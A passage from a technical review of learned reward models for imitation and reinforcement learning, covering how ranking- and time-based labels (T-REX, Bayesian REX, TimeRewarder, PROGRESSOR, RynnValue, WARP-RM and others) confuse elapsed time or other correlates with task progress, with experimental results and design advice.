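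D-REX did better than the survival reward in every game but Pong, so its learned rewards captured more than survival. However, agents trained on the survival reward also beat the best demonstration in Beam Rider, Breakout and Q\*bert, so outperforming the demonstrator in those games is weak evidence that a learned reward captures the task. Results in Enduro and Seaquest are more informative because an agent can have a long episode in either game without playing.

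The D-REX paper also gives a theoretical argument that a few comparisons can rule out most wrong rewards. If each comparison is a random constraint on the possible rewards, it eliminates about half of the remaining wrong ones, so seven comparisons eliminate 99 per cent. Comparisons from a real ranking are not random in this sense. If the better trajectory is longer in every pair, no number of comparisons can rule out the hypothesis that longer is better.

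### Policies that do nothing

A ranking is compatible with many different rewards, but T-REX learns only one. In *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020) sample many. Their method, Bayesian REX, first trains a network to summarise each game state as 64 numbers, and a reward is a weighted sum of these numbers. The method then draws 200,000 sets of weights from the posterior, a probability distribution that favours weights that explain the ranking well. To evaluate a policy, the researchers run it 100 times and calculate its return under every sampled reward. This gives an average return and a pessimistic estimate, the 5th percentile, which the policy's return exceeds under 95 per cent of the sampled rewards.

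For each game, 12 demonstrations were ranked by their true scores. While evaluating four snapshots of a learning agent on Beam Rider, a game about shooting down enemy ships, the researchers noticed that the better snapshots also played longer games. They suspected that a policy could exploit this correlation, so they tested one that never takes an action. Its true score was zero in all five games. The table compares this policy with the best of the four snapshots.

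| Game | Doing nothing: steps | Mean | 5th percentile | Best snapshot: steps | Mean | 5th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 99,994 | 102.5 | −1,557.1 | 2,965 | 57.6 | 31.5 |
| Breakout | 7,000 | 41.2 | 1.0 | 1,021 | 13.9 | 6.2 |
| Seaquest | 99,994 | 2,471.6 | 842.5 | 2,265 | 55.8 | 25.3 |
| Enduro | 3,322 | 245.9 | −31.7 | 3,888 | 526.2 | 192.9 |
| Space Invaders | 504 | 18.8 | 3.8 | 848 | 150.5 | 63.8 |

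Doing nothing has a higher mean than the best snapshot in Beam Rider, Breakout and Seaquest, the games in which it makes the episode much longer. This doesn't happen in Space Invaders, because an idle player soon gets shot, or in Enduro, because an idle car's episode is slightly shorter than the best snapshot's.

The 5th percentile exposes the fault in Beam Rider. On average, the sampled rewards give doing nothing about 0.001 per step, compared with 0.019 for the best snapshot, but the idle episode lasts 34 times as long, so its average total is higher. Some samples give idling a small reward per step and others a small penalty, and 100,000 steps magnify the difference. In Breakout, the 5th percentile ranks doing nothing below the best snapshot but above the weakest one.

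In Seaquest, the 5th percentile does not reveal the fault. The average reward per step is about 0.025 both for doing nothing and for the best snapshot, so the learned reward is close to a constant reward for each time step. Even the 5th percentile is positive for the idle policy. The spread of the posterior can reveal a mistake only when some of the sampled rewards don't share it, and here nearly all of them give longer episodes a higher total.

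The researchers corrected this by adding one demonstration, consisting of 3,000 steps of doing nothing, and ranking it last. When they repeated the sampling, the mean for the idle policy fell from 2,471.6 to −321.7, well below the means for all four snapshots.

The pessimistic estimate can also be too low for a good policy. In Breakout, a policy trained on the single most probable reward scored 401 points, but its 5th percentile was −370.2. The best demonstration had scored only 32, so the ranking contained little evidence about play at that level. After the researchers added one game by this policy at the top of the ranking and one idle game at the bottom, the policy's 5th percentile rose to 289.1 and the idle policy's fell to −13.5. The estimate also depends on how uncertainty is calculated. A technique that needs less computation, randomly switching off parts of the network, gave the idle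 policy in Seaquest a 5th percentile of 10,478.5.

Comparing episodes of equal length solves only part of the problem. One of the researchers played Space Invaders in several deliberately bad ways. Hiding behind a barrier scored no points but lasted 938 steps, and its mean predicted return was 83.0. Shooting only some of the aliens scored 315 points in 728 steps, but its mean predicted return was lower, at 56.2. Over the first 600 steps of each game, the three styles that scored the most points also had the three highest predicted returns.

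An earlier version of Bayesian REX produced a looping policy in Beam Rider that moved left and right between two lines of enemy fire. Over 2,000 steps, the later version correctly gave this policy the lowest predicted return of three policies. But it also predicted nearly twice the return for a policy that scored 649 points as for one that scored 2,135.

### Accurate rankings and wrong rewards

Features other than length can also accompany quality. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied what happens when a network predicts rankings correctly for the wrong reasons. They generated 324 trajectories per task by adding different amounts of noise to an expert policy, ranked all 52,326 pairs by true reward, and trained a network with the same loss as T-REX. The table shows the network's accuracy on new pairs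 and how often the resulting policies succeeded.

| Simulated task | Accuracy on new pairs | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In each task, the learned reward was higher for the poor policy trained on it than for the good policy, so insufficient training does not fully explain the failure. The reaching arm folded up and spun because fast joint movement was correlated with slightly higher reward in the training data. The feeding robot moved its spoon past the person's mouth and behind the head. In most trajectories the spoon approached from the front, so moving it further back predicted quality about as well as moving it closer to the mouth. These correlations are unrelated to trajectory length, so comparing trajectories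 of equal length would not remove them.

Tien and colleagues simulated a person who sometimes misjudges which of two trajectories is better. In one set of runs, the simulated person mislabelled just under 3 per cent of the pairs. The resulting policies were far worse than with perfect labels, even though accuracy on new pairs was at least as high.

This seems to conflict with the 15 per cent of errors that T-REX tolerated on Hopper, but the tasks may explain the difference. Tien and colleagues also tested HalfCheetah, where the learned reward roughly agreed with the true one when trained on 7,140 pairs or more. They attribute this to the simplicity of the true reward, which depends almost entirely on forward speed. The successful tests of time rankings all used robots running forwards, so they provide little evidence about tasks such as feeding.

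When the reward network could not observe the food, the robot made only superficial progress, bringing the spoon to the mouth but spilling the food, and success fell from 97.3 to 4.0 per cent. A policy with the same limited view succeeded 99 per cent of the time when trained on the true reward. Observing the food was therefore necessary for learning the reward but not for performing the task.

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) prove that a ranking method in the style of T-REX and D-REX can learn a misleading reward even when the demonstrations are almost perfect. They measure error by how far the truly best policy falls short of the optimum under the learned reward. For some datasets, the ranking method's error stays above a fixed amount, while the upper bound on their own method's error can be arbitrarily small.

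A made-up bandit problem, in which an agent repeatedly chooses one of several levers, shows how this can happen. Lever a pays 1, and levers b and c pay nothing. The better trajectory pulls a 98 times and b twice. The worse one pulls a 97 times and c three times. The difference between their predicted returns is

r(a) + 2r(b) − 3r(c)

If the rewards must be non-negative and add up to 1, the best fit to the ranking puts all the reward on b, because b has the largest positive coefficient. A policy trained on this reward always pulls b and earns no true reward. Lengthening the trajectories to 1,000 pulls, with 998 and 997 pulls of a, brings both closer to perfect play but leaves the difference between them, and therefore the mistake, unchanged.

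Kim and colleagues avoid such errors by using a stated limit on how far each demonstrator falls short of the best possible return. If we know that the better trajectory falls at most 2 per cent short, we can rule out a reward on b alone, because the trajectory would then fall 98 per cent short. Timestamps give the order of the trajectories but don't provide this limit.

### What to control for

Ranking by score does not remove the length confound. The rankings behind the Beam Rider result were correct, but better players survived longer. Before training, an engineer can count how often the longer trajectory in a pair is also the better one. If it nearly always is, the ranking needs more pairs in which the shorter trajectory is better.

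A few pairs in which the shorter trajectory is better can have a large effect. With a constant reward of 0.05 per step, a pair in which a 200-step trajectory beats a 100-step one adds about 0.0067 to the loss, while a pair in which the 100-step trajectory is better adds about 5.0, roughly 750 times as much. Long trajectories of idling or pointless repetition, ranked last, are easy to produce and provide such pairs.

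In goal-reaching tasks, the learned reward often favors short episodes instead. A robot that inserts a peg finishes early, while one that fails keeps trying until time runs out, so a constant negative reward at every step fits the ranking. If dropping the peg also ends the episode, the policy can learn to drop it immediately. Quick failures ranked below slow successes are the useful counterexamples in this case.

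When the pieces have equal length, adding a constant to the reward at every step doesn't change the loss, so the engineer also has to choose that constant. One reasonable choice is to subtract the average reward of an idle trajectory, so that waiting gets zero reward on average. Training a second network on pieces that start at the same point in both episodes is a useful check. If its rewards differ greatly from those of a network trained with T-REX's rule, the T-REX network has probably learned to reward being late in an episode.

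An engineer who ranks trajectories by time needs to check what else changed as the learner improved, such as its speed, its style of movement, the lighting or the wear on a gripper. Using trajectories from several learners makes it less likely that one learner's habits will correlate with quality. The engineer should also compare a sample of the ranking with actual outcomes and move failures from late in training down. The 15 per cent tolerance from Hopper is too generous for a task whose success depends on more than one simple quantity.

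## Scoring single frames by their place in the video

Labeling individual frames gives a target for each moment of a video, which ranking whole trajectories does not, and an engineer can compute the labels from timestamps alone. Some formulas compare a frame with the length of the recording, while others compare it with another frame, a goal image or the moment of completion. This choice determines how much a pause in the demonstration distorts the labels.

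The table applies them to the 100-step peg recording, in which the arm stands still from step 31 to step 50. This assumes that the frames in the pause are identical and that nothing in the network's input indicates the time.

| Label | Input | Training target | Best prediction for the pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position in the recording | one frame | t/T | 0.405 |
| Order | two frames, scored separately | the later frame scores higher | one score, between those of steps 30 and 51 |
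| Signed distance | frames u and v | (v − u)/(T − 1) | 0 between any two of its frames |
| Progress between two images | start i, current frame j, goal g | (j − i)/(g − i) | 0.40, with the first and last frames as start and goal |
| Distance to a goal image | current frame and goal image | no number for a single frame | one distance |
| Time left | one or more frames | T − t | 59.5 steps |
| Judgement of a vision-language model | shuffled frames and an instruction | none | probably similar percentages |

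### Position in the recording

Regression to t/T trains a network to minimise the squared error (Φ(s) − t/T)², averaged over all frames. As in the first peg example, every frame of the pause gets the average label of the paused frames, 0.405. The score is 0.30 just before the pause, at step 30, and 0.51 just after it, at step 51. It therefore rises by 0.105 when the arm stops and again when it starts moving. Each rise equals ten and a half steps of work, because the score rises by 0.01 per step while the arm is working. Together they add 0.21, slightly more than the whole insertion.

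Adding a recording without the pause does little to correct this. The 80-step version contains one frame of the arm holding the peg at that spot, labeled 0.375, but the recording with the pause contains twenty, so the average over all 21 frames is 0.404. The slowest demonstrator has the most influence on the label of any state where people hesitate. Keeping one frame from each run of identical frames evens out the weighting, but the remaining labels are still based on elapsed time that includes the pause.

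This label is attractive because it is simple. It needs no goal image, and its score has a fixed range that an engineer can read directly. But the same state gets different labels in fast and slow recordings. *TimeRewarder* tested a single-frame version on simulated robot tasks, using the difference between successive predictions as the reward. Policies trained this way did worse than those trained with the paper's own two-frame label.

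### Order and signed distance between two frames

Yang and colleagues train Rank2Reward with the Bradley–Terry loss, −log σ(u(i) − u(j)), where i is the later frame of a pair and j the earlier one. The loss uses only the order of the frames.

Two identical frames have the same score u, so the model gives either order a probability of 0.5, and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69, whatever the network's weights. Pairs from within the pause therefore contribute no gradient, and the pause gets a single score above everything before it and below everything after it. The ranking loss handles the pause better than regression does, as long as no time cue is available.

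However, the gap between two frames' scores doesn't measure the work between them. If one frame always follows another, the loss keeps falling as the gap widens, so the gap's final size depends on the network and on how long training lasts. If two situations can occur in either order, the gap settles at the logarithm of the odds that one comes before the other. An order that holds in 90 per cent of pairs gives a gap of log 9, or about 2.2, whether the situations are one second or one minute of work apart.

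Yang and colleagues set the score of the first frame to 0 and convert the score u(s) of a state s into the probability that s ranks above the first frame, 1/(1 + exp(−u(s))). This probability starts at 0.5 and levels off near 1. A score of 5 gives 0.993 and a score of 10 gives 0.99995, so if u has reached 5 when the peg is above the hole, inserting it can raise the probability by less than 0.01. The reward is the logarithm of this probability, plus a term that guards against states unlike those in the demonstrations.

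*TimeRewarder* predicts the size of the time gap between two frames as well as its direction. Its network receives frames u and v and predicts (v − u)/(T − 1), which is positive if v comes later. In the peg recording, the carry from step 50 to step 80 has a label of 30/99, or 0.30, and the reversed pair has a label of −0.30. The reward at each step is the predicted distance from the current frame to the next one.

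Training on both orders of each pair gives the right reward for waiting. The pair (31, 50) is labeled 19/99 and the pair (50, 31) is labeled −19/99. If the two frames are identical, the best prediction is the average of the labels, which is 0, so a robot that holds still gets no reward.

The reward for entering the pause is still too high. The labels for pairs that start at step 30 and end in one of the pause's twenty frames range from 1/99 to 20/99, with an average of 0.106. The method reduces this error by sampling pairs with probability proportional to 1/Δ, where Δ is the number of steps between the two frames. This gives short gaps more weight and lowers the average to about 0.06, which is still about six times the label for one ordinary step.

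The team tested these choices by removing them one at a time:

- Without the reversed pairs, performance dropped sharply on two tasks in which the robot often fails to grasp an object. The network had scored failed grasps as partial progress.
- With uniform sampling instead of the preference for short gaps, performance fell on two tasks that require precise contact.
- The network normally outputs probabilities for 20 bins between −1 and 1, and training spreads each label over the two nearest bins. Predicting a single number instead caused large drops on tasks with a long preparation and a brief decisive action, such as lifting a ball.

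Signed distance gives a score that can fall and doesn't require a goal image. But the label still depends on the length of the recording. Getting from the grasp to the point above the hole counts as 50/99, or 0.51, when the recording includes the pause and 30/79, or 0.38, when it doesn't.

Repeated views also remain a problem, because frames that look the same still get the average of their labels. The proposed fix is to supply a short history of frames, which can distinguish them but may also reveal how much time has passed.

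### Progress towards a goal image

A goal image lets one network serve many tasks, because the picture specifies what the robot should achieve. Ayalew, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *PROGRESSOR*, train a network on three frames from the same video, a start i, a current frame j and a goal g. The target is

|j − i| / |g − i|

Recording the same motion at twice the frame rate leaves this ratio unchanged. But the start and goal can be any two frames up to 2,000 frames apart, so the same pause can have very different labels. In the peg recording, the pause's average label is 0.40 when the start and goal are the first and last frames, but 0.5 when they are steps 30 and 51, as if waiting were the whole task.

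The network predicts a normal distribution instead of a single number, and training minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of mismatch, between this distribution and a narrow one centred on the label. When identical frames have different labels, a wide distribution fits best. With the first and last frames as start and goal, the best-fit standard deviation is about 0.059 during the pause, compared with 0.010 for a frame with an unambiguous label.

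The spread affects the reward, which is the predicted mean minus 0.4 times the entropy, because entropy grows with the spread. In an ideal fit, the paused state's reward is reduced by 0.4 × ln(0.059/0.010), or about 0.7, relative to an unambiguous state, which is more than its predicted mean of 0.40. The penalty discourages the robot from stalling there, but it also applies when the robot is only passing through. The effect should be weaker in practice, because networks fit less exactly and the method sets a minimum for the target's spread.

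PROGRESSOR's label can't be negative, so it can't represent a frame from before the start. Ayalew and colleagues say the method assumes linear progress and is unsuitable for tasks with cyclic observations. A single normal distribution can't express that a view could come from either near the beginning or near the end.

*VIP* (2022) trains a network φ on videos of people doing everyday things. The network turns each image into a vector, and a state's score is the negative of the distance between its vector and the goal image's vector. The method can then supply a reward for a new robot task from a picture of the desired result.

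The loss sets no target for a single frame. Let d(t) be the distance from frame t to the goal, N the number of steps and γ a discount factor. The *TimeRewarder* team, following VIP's pseudocode and released code, writes the loss for one video as

(1 − γ)d(0) + log [(1/N) Σ exp(γd(t+1) − d(t))] + 1

The first term pulls the starting frame towards the goal. The second falls when each frame is farther from the goal than the frame after it. One family of distances that fits this pattern is

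d(t) = c(1 − γ^(N−t))/(1 − γ)

which is a discounted count of the steps left, multiplied by a constant c. With γ = 0.99 and c = 1, the distance is 50.5 with 70 steps left and 39.5 with 50 steps left. If the network could tell the frames of the pause apart, the distance would shrink by about 11 while the arm did nothing. Identical frames have identical vectors, so without a time cue the distance stays level.

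Substituting these distances into the loss gives 1 − cγ^N. Increasing c always lowers the loss, so it has no minimum and the scale of the score is arbitrary. The team reports that training ends up near a scaled version of this solution, but this is not guaranteed. VIP's printed equation has a different sign from its pseudocode, and the proof applies only to the pseudocode.

Distance in a representation is also the same in both directions, although smoothing a garment is much harder than crumpling it. Despite these weaknesses, the designer gets a reusable visual score, but it requires a suitable goal picture. One with the hole in a different place on the table could be a poor target.

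### Time left until completion

Counting backwards from the end limits which labels a pause distorts. If the peg recording runs at ten steps per second, the robot has 7 seconds left when it grasps the peg and 2 seconds left when the peg is above the hole. Without the pause, it would have 5 and 2 seconds left. The pause changes the time-left labels only before and during it, whereas it also changes the time label t/T at the hole, from 0.75 to 0.80.

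*RynnValue* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to predict how many seconds remain until the task is complete. The label is max(0, t_G − t), where t is the time of the frame and t_G is the moment of completion, and the score is the negative of the prediction. A second output predicts the signed time between successive input frames. The training data consist of more than 7,000 hours of video from robots, simulators and people, divided into about 3 million segments, each with an instruction.

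Frames after completion get a label of 0, so extra footage at the end doesn't distort the labels if the cutoff for completion is right. By default the cutoff is the end of the segment, and some datasets are trimmed further. Labels in seconds also mean the same thing in every task, so a short reach and a long cleaning job don't both have to fit a scale from 0 to 1.

However, the label depends on the demonstrator's pace as well as the remaining work. Liang and colleagues point out that a slow but correct performance has more time left than a fast one in the same task state. A robot that must move slowly around fragile objects would look farther from success than a careless one.

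RECAP, the training recipe for the robot model π\*0.6, estimates how well a particular policy will do from each state. According to Liang and colleagues, it fits a value function to the returns in the collected data. With a reward of −1 per step and no discounting, the return in a successful attempt is again minus the number of steps left.

If failure carries a penalty, this kind of value can also be learned from failed attempts, unlike t/T. But it depends on the policy that collected the data. A poor policy might take 60 steps to insert a peg that a better one inserts in 20, so the designer has to refit the value function as the policy improves.

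### Asking a vision-language model

A large vision-language model can estimate progress without any training on the robot's task. Ma, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners*, call their method Generative Value Learning, or GVL. It works as follows:

1. Take 30 frames from the video.
2. Give the model the first frame as a known starting point and shuffle the frames it has to score.
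3. Ask for the percentage of the task completed in each shuffled frame. The model gives its answers one after another, so each can take account of the earlier ones.
4. Put the scores back into the original order.

Marking the first frame is necessary because many videos look equally plausible when played backwards. A video of a robot taking a cup off a shelf could, in reverse, pass for one of a robot putting it there.

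In the peg recording, about six of the 30 frames come from the pause. Nothing visible in these frames shows their order, so the model should give them similar percentages. However, worked examples can reintroduce elapsed time as a measure of progress. Ma and colleagues improve GVL by showing the model other shuffled videos with target percentages, computed as t/T. An example with a long pause would give the model the wrong scale, because t/T keeps rising while the task makes no progress.

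GVL doesn't require the designer to collect training data for each task, but its scores depend on what a general-purpose model can make out from the camera view. The model also needs to see the surrounding frames. When it scored one frame at a time, the correlation between scores and frame order fell from 0.74 to −0.08 on a dataset of robot demonstrations.

### How inputs reveal the time

The predictions in the table assume that the network has no information about how much time has passed. Many inputs provide that information, most obviously a frame index, but also the length of the history. Suppose that demonstrations last between 90 and 110 steps and the network receives every frame so far. It can then predict t/T to within 0.1 by dividing the number of frames by 100, without using any information about the peg.

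Training encourages the network to use cues that track time. With regression, the labels in the pause have a variance of about 0.0033, and such a cue can remove all of that error. With ranking, each pair of frames from the pause has a loss of 0.69 if the frames are identical. If a shadow moves across the table while the arm waits, the network can lower that loss almost to zero by scoring the frames by the shadow's position, and ranking then loses its advantage over regression.

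Bruce, Anand and colleagues (2023), in *Learning About Progress From Experts*, show what this does to a policy. They studied NetHack, a game in which a player explores a randomly generated dungeon shown as text characters. Their network predicts the signed number of steps between two screens from the same game. Because games can be extremely long, the target is logarithmic:

sign(j − i) × log(1 + |j − i|)

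The game's screen includes a timer. When the timer was visible, the network fitted the training data much better but relied almost exclusively on it. The resulting reward was worse than the one learned with the timer hidden. It led to poor exploration in the two tasks where the researchers compared them, because almost any action, even a meaningless one, advances the clock.

In their main experiments, Bruce and colleagues replaced the timer with zeros in the input of every method they compared. The network then responded to the dungeon map, the depth reached and the character's statistics. The timer was easy to mask because the game displays it explicitly. They note that subtler timing information is harder to remove, and that a timer might help in a task such as balancing a pole, where nothing visible changes as the task advances.

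The order of the input frames can also reveal how much time has passed. When Ma and colleagues gave their vision-language model the frames in chronological order, its scores rose steadily for successful and failed attempts alike. When they shuffled the frames, the scores distinguished the two groups. They had not given the model any time labels, so they suggest that the steady rise comes from its earlier training on ordered videos.

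RynnValue's training discourages the model from mistaking elapsed time for progress in several ways. It samples eight frames at irregular times, so the model can't assume equal gaps. Half of the training sequences are in random order, and the rest run mostly forwards with occasional steps back. The model also can't use its internal computation of one frame's value to extrapolate the next frame's value. After training, the model receives frames in their normal order.

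Huang and colleagues removed parts of this design and measured how well the model ranked 976 robot trajectories by quality. They used Kendall's τ, which is 1 when a ranking matches the true one exactly and about 0 when it is random.

| Version of RynnValue | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|
| Full model | 0.704 |
| Without the barrier between value estimates | 0.611 |
| Without the signed time between frames | 0.578 |
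| Evenly spaced frames | 0.207 |
| Without shuffling | 0.159 |

Another model, Robometer, scored 0.292 when trained only on normalised progress. Huang and colleagues present the difference between 0.292 and 0.704 as support for labelling by seconds left. But without shuffling, their model scores lower than Robometer, so the new label can't explain the improvement by itself.

ReWiND, another reward model, limits the use of the position code, the part of the input that marks each frame's place in a sequence. Liang and colleagues report that ReWiND adds this code only to the first frame, so that the network can't use elapsed time to predict progress. The network can still identify the start, which serves the same purpose as the marked first frame in GVL. But if the network receives the whole history, the number of frames could still reveal the elapsed time, so removing the code from later frames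 is safest when combined with random sampling.

### What policies trained on these labels achieved

Despite these faults, researchers have trained useful policies with time labels. Bruce and colleagues illustrate one reason with a 200-by-200 grid. Their demonstrator moved at random 97.5 per cent of the time and took the best step the rest of the time. A model of the time between positions still pointed smoothly towards the goal, because the random movements cancelled out over many demonstrations and left the slight drift. A learner given extra reward from this model found much more direct paths than the demonstrator or a learner without the reward.

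In NetHack, the model was trained on 16,478 recorded sessions by ten expert players. The agent received the task's own reward plus a small reward for the estimated progress over the last eight steps. It earned rewards on four tasks where the competing methods earned none. Only about 55 per cent of the model's predictions were within half of the true distance. Measuring progress from the start of the game, where errors over long distances matter more, worked poorly.

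Yang and colleagues compared Rank2Reward with GAIL on a real robot arm, using videos without recorded actions. GAIL rewards a policy for visiting states that a classifier can't distinguish from the demonstrator's. It is similar to Rank2Reward without the ranking, so the comparison gives a fair idea of what frame order contributes.

| Task | Measure | Rank2Reward | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | distance from goal (cm) | 0.31 | 0.43 |
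| Pushing | distance from goal (cm) | 0 | 1.26 |
| Pushing around an obstacle | steps needed to learn | 4,391 | failed |
| Opening a drawer | steps needed to learn | 6,079 | failed |
| Sweeping | objects left on the table | 0% | 60% |
| Drawing | steps needed to learn | 79 | failed |

Even the harder tasks took less than two hours of practice. In simulation, Rank2Reward was clearly ahead on four of eight tasks from Meta-World, a benchmark for table-top robot arms. On pushing and door opening, it did worse than a method that compares the robot's trajectory directly with the demonstrations.

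With 100 demonstration videos per task, TimeRewarder had the highest final success rate and learned fastest on nine of ten Meta-World tasks. It succeeded almost every time on nine tasks within 200,000 steps of practice. It also outperformed Meta-World's handwritten reward on nine tasks. The team attributes this to the handwritten reward's limited guidance before the robot touches the object.

These policies also received a signal whenever they succeeded. The team scaled the signal's weight to ten times the largest learned reward in early practice, so the time labels were mainly needed to guide the robot to its first successes. The paper also describes an experiment without this signal, which produced only partial completion and no successes after 200,000 frames. The wording doesn't make clear whether this result applies to TimeRewarder or only to an imitation method in the same comparison.

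PROGRESSOR used no success signal in its six Meta-World tasks. In drawer opening and hammering, it passed the other methods' final results after a tenth of the training. It also learned to insert a peg and open a door, tasks at which almost all the others failed. Part of the result comes from the way PROGRESSOR keeps adjusting its scores during practice, but even without this adjustment it beat the other methods at drawer opening and reaching.

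Ayalew and colleagues trained a policy on a real robot to copy demonstrations weighted by scores learned from kitchen videos. Each of the four tasks had 40 demonstrations, half of them failures, such as a gripper closing a few centimetres from a cup. In all four tasks, PROGRESSOR's weights produced a better policy than VIP's weights or equal weights. A frame's weight is exp(0.1 × score), so raising its score by 1 increases its influence by only about 11 per cent, which makes PROGRESSOR's clear advantage surprising.

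Policies trained on a fixed set of recordings, using RynnValue's scores and human success labels, succeeded in 82.5 per cent of trials on four real tasks, compared with 63.8 per cent with Robometer and 22.5 per cent with the success labels alone. When the robots practised further, success rates were 72.5 per cent with RynnValue, 52.5 per cent with Robometer and 48.8 per cent with the labels alone. A separate experiment used RynnValue to discard poor segments before a policy copied the rest. Average success rose from 35 to 42.5 per cent, but success at putting a box in a drawer fell from 40 per cent to zero. Huang and colleagues suspect that the model discarded useful segments because the cameras didn't show the grip and alignment clearly enough.

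The results for GVL show that a policy's success depends on how accurate the score is for its task. Ma and colleagues gave more weight to demonstrated actions that raised the score, then tested the resulting policies ten times on each of seven real tasks. Success improved on four tasks, stayed the same on one and fell on two, and the average was 57 per cent with the weights and 54 per cent without them. The two tasks where success fell, opening a drawer and removing gears, were also those where GVL's scores agreed least with the order of the frames. The overhead camera did not show enough detail to tell how far either task had advanced.

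## Adding examples in which progress stops or reverses

A time label never falls during a recording, so a network trained only on time labels from successful videos gets no example of a score that should go down. Engineers can add such examples by editing successful videos so that the action stops or runs backwards, or by including recordings of real mistakes. Edited videos need no annotation, but a robot in a reversed video may look quite different from a robot making a mistake.

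### Rewound and repeated frames

The reward model ReWiND plays a successful video forwards to some frame and then backwards for a stretch, and the time labels decrease as the video reverses. For example, if the peg recording plays forwards to step 80 and then back to step 60, the label rises to 0.80 and then falls to 0.60, as if the arm had carried the peg to the hole and then taken it part of the way back.

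Rewinding helps only if the network receives more than one frame at a time. A network that scores single frames learns nothing new, because the frame from step 60 has the label 0.60 in either direction. A network that receives the whole clip so far can no longer rely on counting frames, because after 100 frames the label is 0.60 in the rewound clip and 1 in the original. However, rewinding keeps the errors already in the time labels. When the 20-step pause plays backwards, the label falls from 0.50 to 0.31 although the arm is standing still.

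In *World Value Models for Robotic Manipulation*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) also include stretches in which progress stops. According to Liang and colleagues, the method divides the time labels into chunks and keeps, repeats or reverses the frames of each chunk. If one chunk covers steps 61 to 70 of the peg recording, the label rises from 0.61 to 0.70 when the method keeps the chunk, stays level when it repeats a single frame, and falls when it reverses the chunk.

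The underlying network is a world model, which learns from video how scenes develop over time. Wang, Li and colleagues argue that this suits the task better than a vision-language model, which is trained mostly on still or widely spaced images. They also published Suboptimal-Value-Bench, a set of 800 trajectories from several kinds of robot, with flaws such as hesitation and retries. People labelled the frames, so a score that rises during a pause counts as wrong. Their model had the best results both on this benchmark and on standard tests with expert recordings. It differs from earlier methods in both the world model and the edited chunks, so these results don't show how much the edited chunks contributed.

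### Varying the speed of playback

Yu, Goldberg and colleagues (2026), in *WARP-RM*, vary the speed of playback as well as its direction. They make each training clip from 32 frames of a successful demonstration:

1. Draw a random playback speed for each gap between frames. Neighbouring speeds are correlated, so the clip speeds up and slows down fairly smoothly.
2. Reverse the direction at random points, about once per clip, and flip the direction of the whole clip half of the time.
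3. Label each frame with its signed distance in time from the first frame of the clip, divided by 46.5 seconds, the length of a clip at normal speed.

After training, the model receives frames 1.5 seconds apart, and the change in its predictions between consecutive frames gives a speed of progress. A speed of 1 is the average pace of the training demonstrations, 0 means the task has stalled, and a negative speed means it is going backwards. A motionless clip resembles one in extreme slow motion, which is probably why the model gives pauses a speed near 0. The team also trained it on only the 1,950 shortest demonstrations, which should contain few pauses.

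The team used these speeds to choose training data for a robot that learns to fold T-shirts by imitation. They kept only the one-second segments of demonstrations that ended at a speed above 1, and gave faster segments more weight. The table compares this method with imitating all the data, on datasets that include progressively longer and clumsier demonstrations.

| Longest demonstration | Imitating everything: successes | Folds per hour | With WARP-RM: successes | Folds per hour |
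|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds | 20/20 | 31.6 | 20/20 | 56.3 |
| 90 seconds | 2/20 | 1.5 | 19/20 | 27.4 |
| 120 seconds | 0/20 | 0 | 14/20 | 16.3 |

Detecting reversals explains little of this gain, most of which came from discarding slow progress. When the team discarded only the pieces with a speed of 0 or less from the 90-second dataset, 97 per cent of the data remained and the policy succeeded in 3 of 20 trials.

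In a simulated task, a robot puts six bottles in a bin. WARP-RM and ReWiND each chose 31.5 per cent of the data for a policy to imitate. The policy placed an average of 4.53 bottles with WARP-RM's choice, 3.78 with ReWiND's, 3.77 with a random choice and 3.89 with all the data. Both models train on reversed playback, so that alone isn't enough to make a score useful for choosing data. The difference may come from the labels, because ReWiND predicts a frame's position in the whole recording, while WARP-RM predicts movement within a clip.

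### A dropped object falls forwards in time

Real setbacks look different from successful videos played in reverse. When the grasp in the peg recording plays backwards, the arm lowers the peg to the table, opens its gripper and backs away. In a real accident, the peg slips out and falls while the gripper stays in the air. A model could learn that putting the peg back loses progress and still fail to recognize a drop. Yu and colleagues acknowledge this problem and note that ReWiND also calls such reversals physically implausible. They advise engineers to check whether reversed examples work for their own task.

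WARP-RM did well in the paper's own test, which used 452 expert recordings of shirt folding in which independent annotators had already marked mistakes. In 23 of 24 cases, it gave a lower speed during the mistake than during a productive stretch of equal length from the same recording. Its AUROC for telling mistaken frames from productive ones was 0.83, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.61 for the robot's own speed of movement and 0.68 for the change in the visible area of the shirt. Cloth may be a favourable case, however, because a shirt that the robot has crumpled again looks much like one it hasn't smoothed yet.

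*RoboValue* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested reward and value models more broadly, on 35 two-armed tasks, with less encouraging results. Its recordings include sets that begin with the same kind of mistake, which the operator then fixes, tries and fails to fix, or ignores. Models that tracked forward progress well could still respond poorly when the task went backwards. Some scores recovered after a failed attempt at a repair. Others rose while a video played in reverse, so a model can fail on reversed videos however realistic those videos are.

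One alternative is to simulate the accidents. Liang and colleagues cite DenseReward, which trains on simulated trajectories containing failures and recoveries. In simulation, a dropped peg falls forwards in time, as a real one does, but the simulator has to model the contact between peg and gripper reasonably well.

### Marking the start of a correction

Demonstrations often contain real setbacks that the demonstrator then corrects. In *Beyond Monotonic Progress*, Qin, Lu and colleagues (2026) use these corrections in a method called Retry-Supervised Value Learning (ReTVL). For each mistake, an annotator marks only the moment when the correction starts.

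The choice of this moment matters because people agree most closely on when a correction starts. Three annotators differed by an average of 0.19 seconds on when it started, 0.51 seconds on when the execution began to go wrong, and 0.66 seconds on when the recovery was complete.

ReTVL assumes that the score should fall until the correction starts and rise afterwards. It defines three windows around the marked moment, using five frames per second:

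- The window before the correction runs from 2.4 to 0.4 seconds before the mark.
- The window at the correction covers the mark and 0.2 seconds on either side.
- The window after the correction runs from 0.4 to 2.4 seconds after the mark.

The method then draws pairs of moments. A moment from before or after the correction should score higher than one at the correction. If both moments come from the same side, the one farther from the mark should score higher. For a better moment with score V⁺ and a worse one with score V⁻, the loss is

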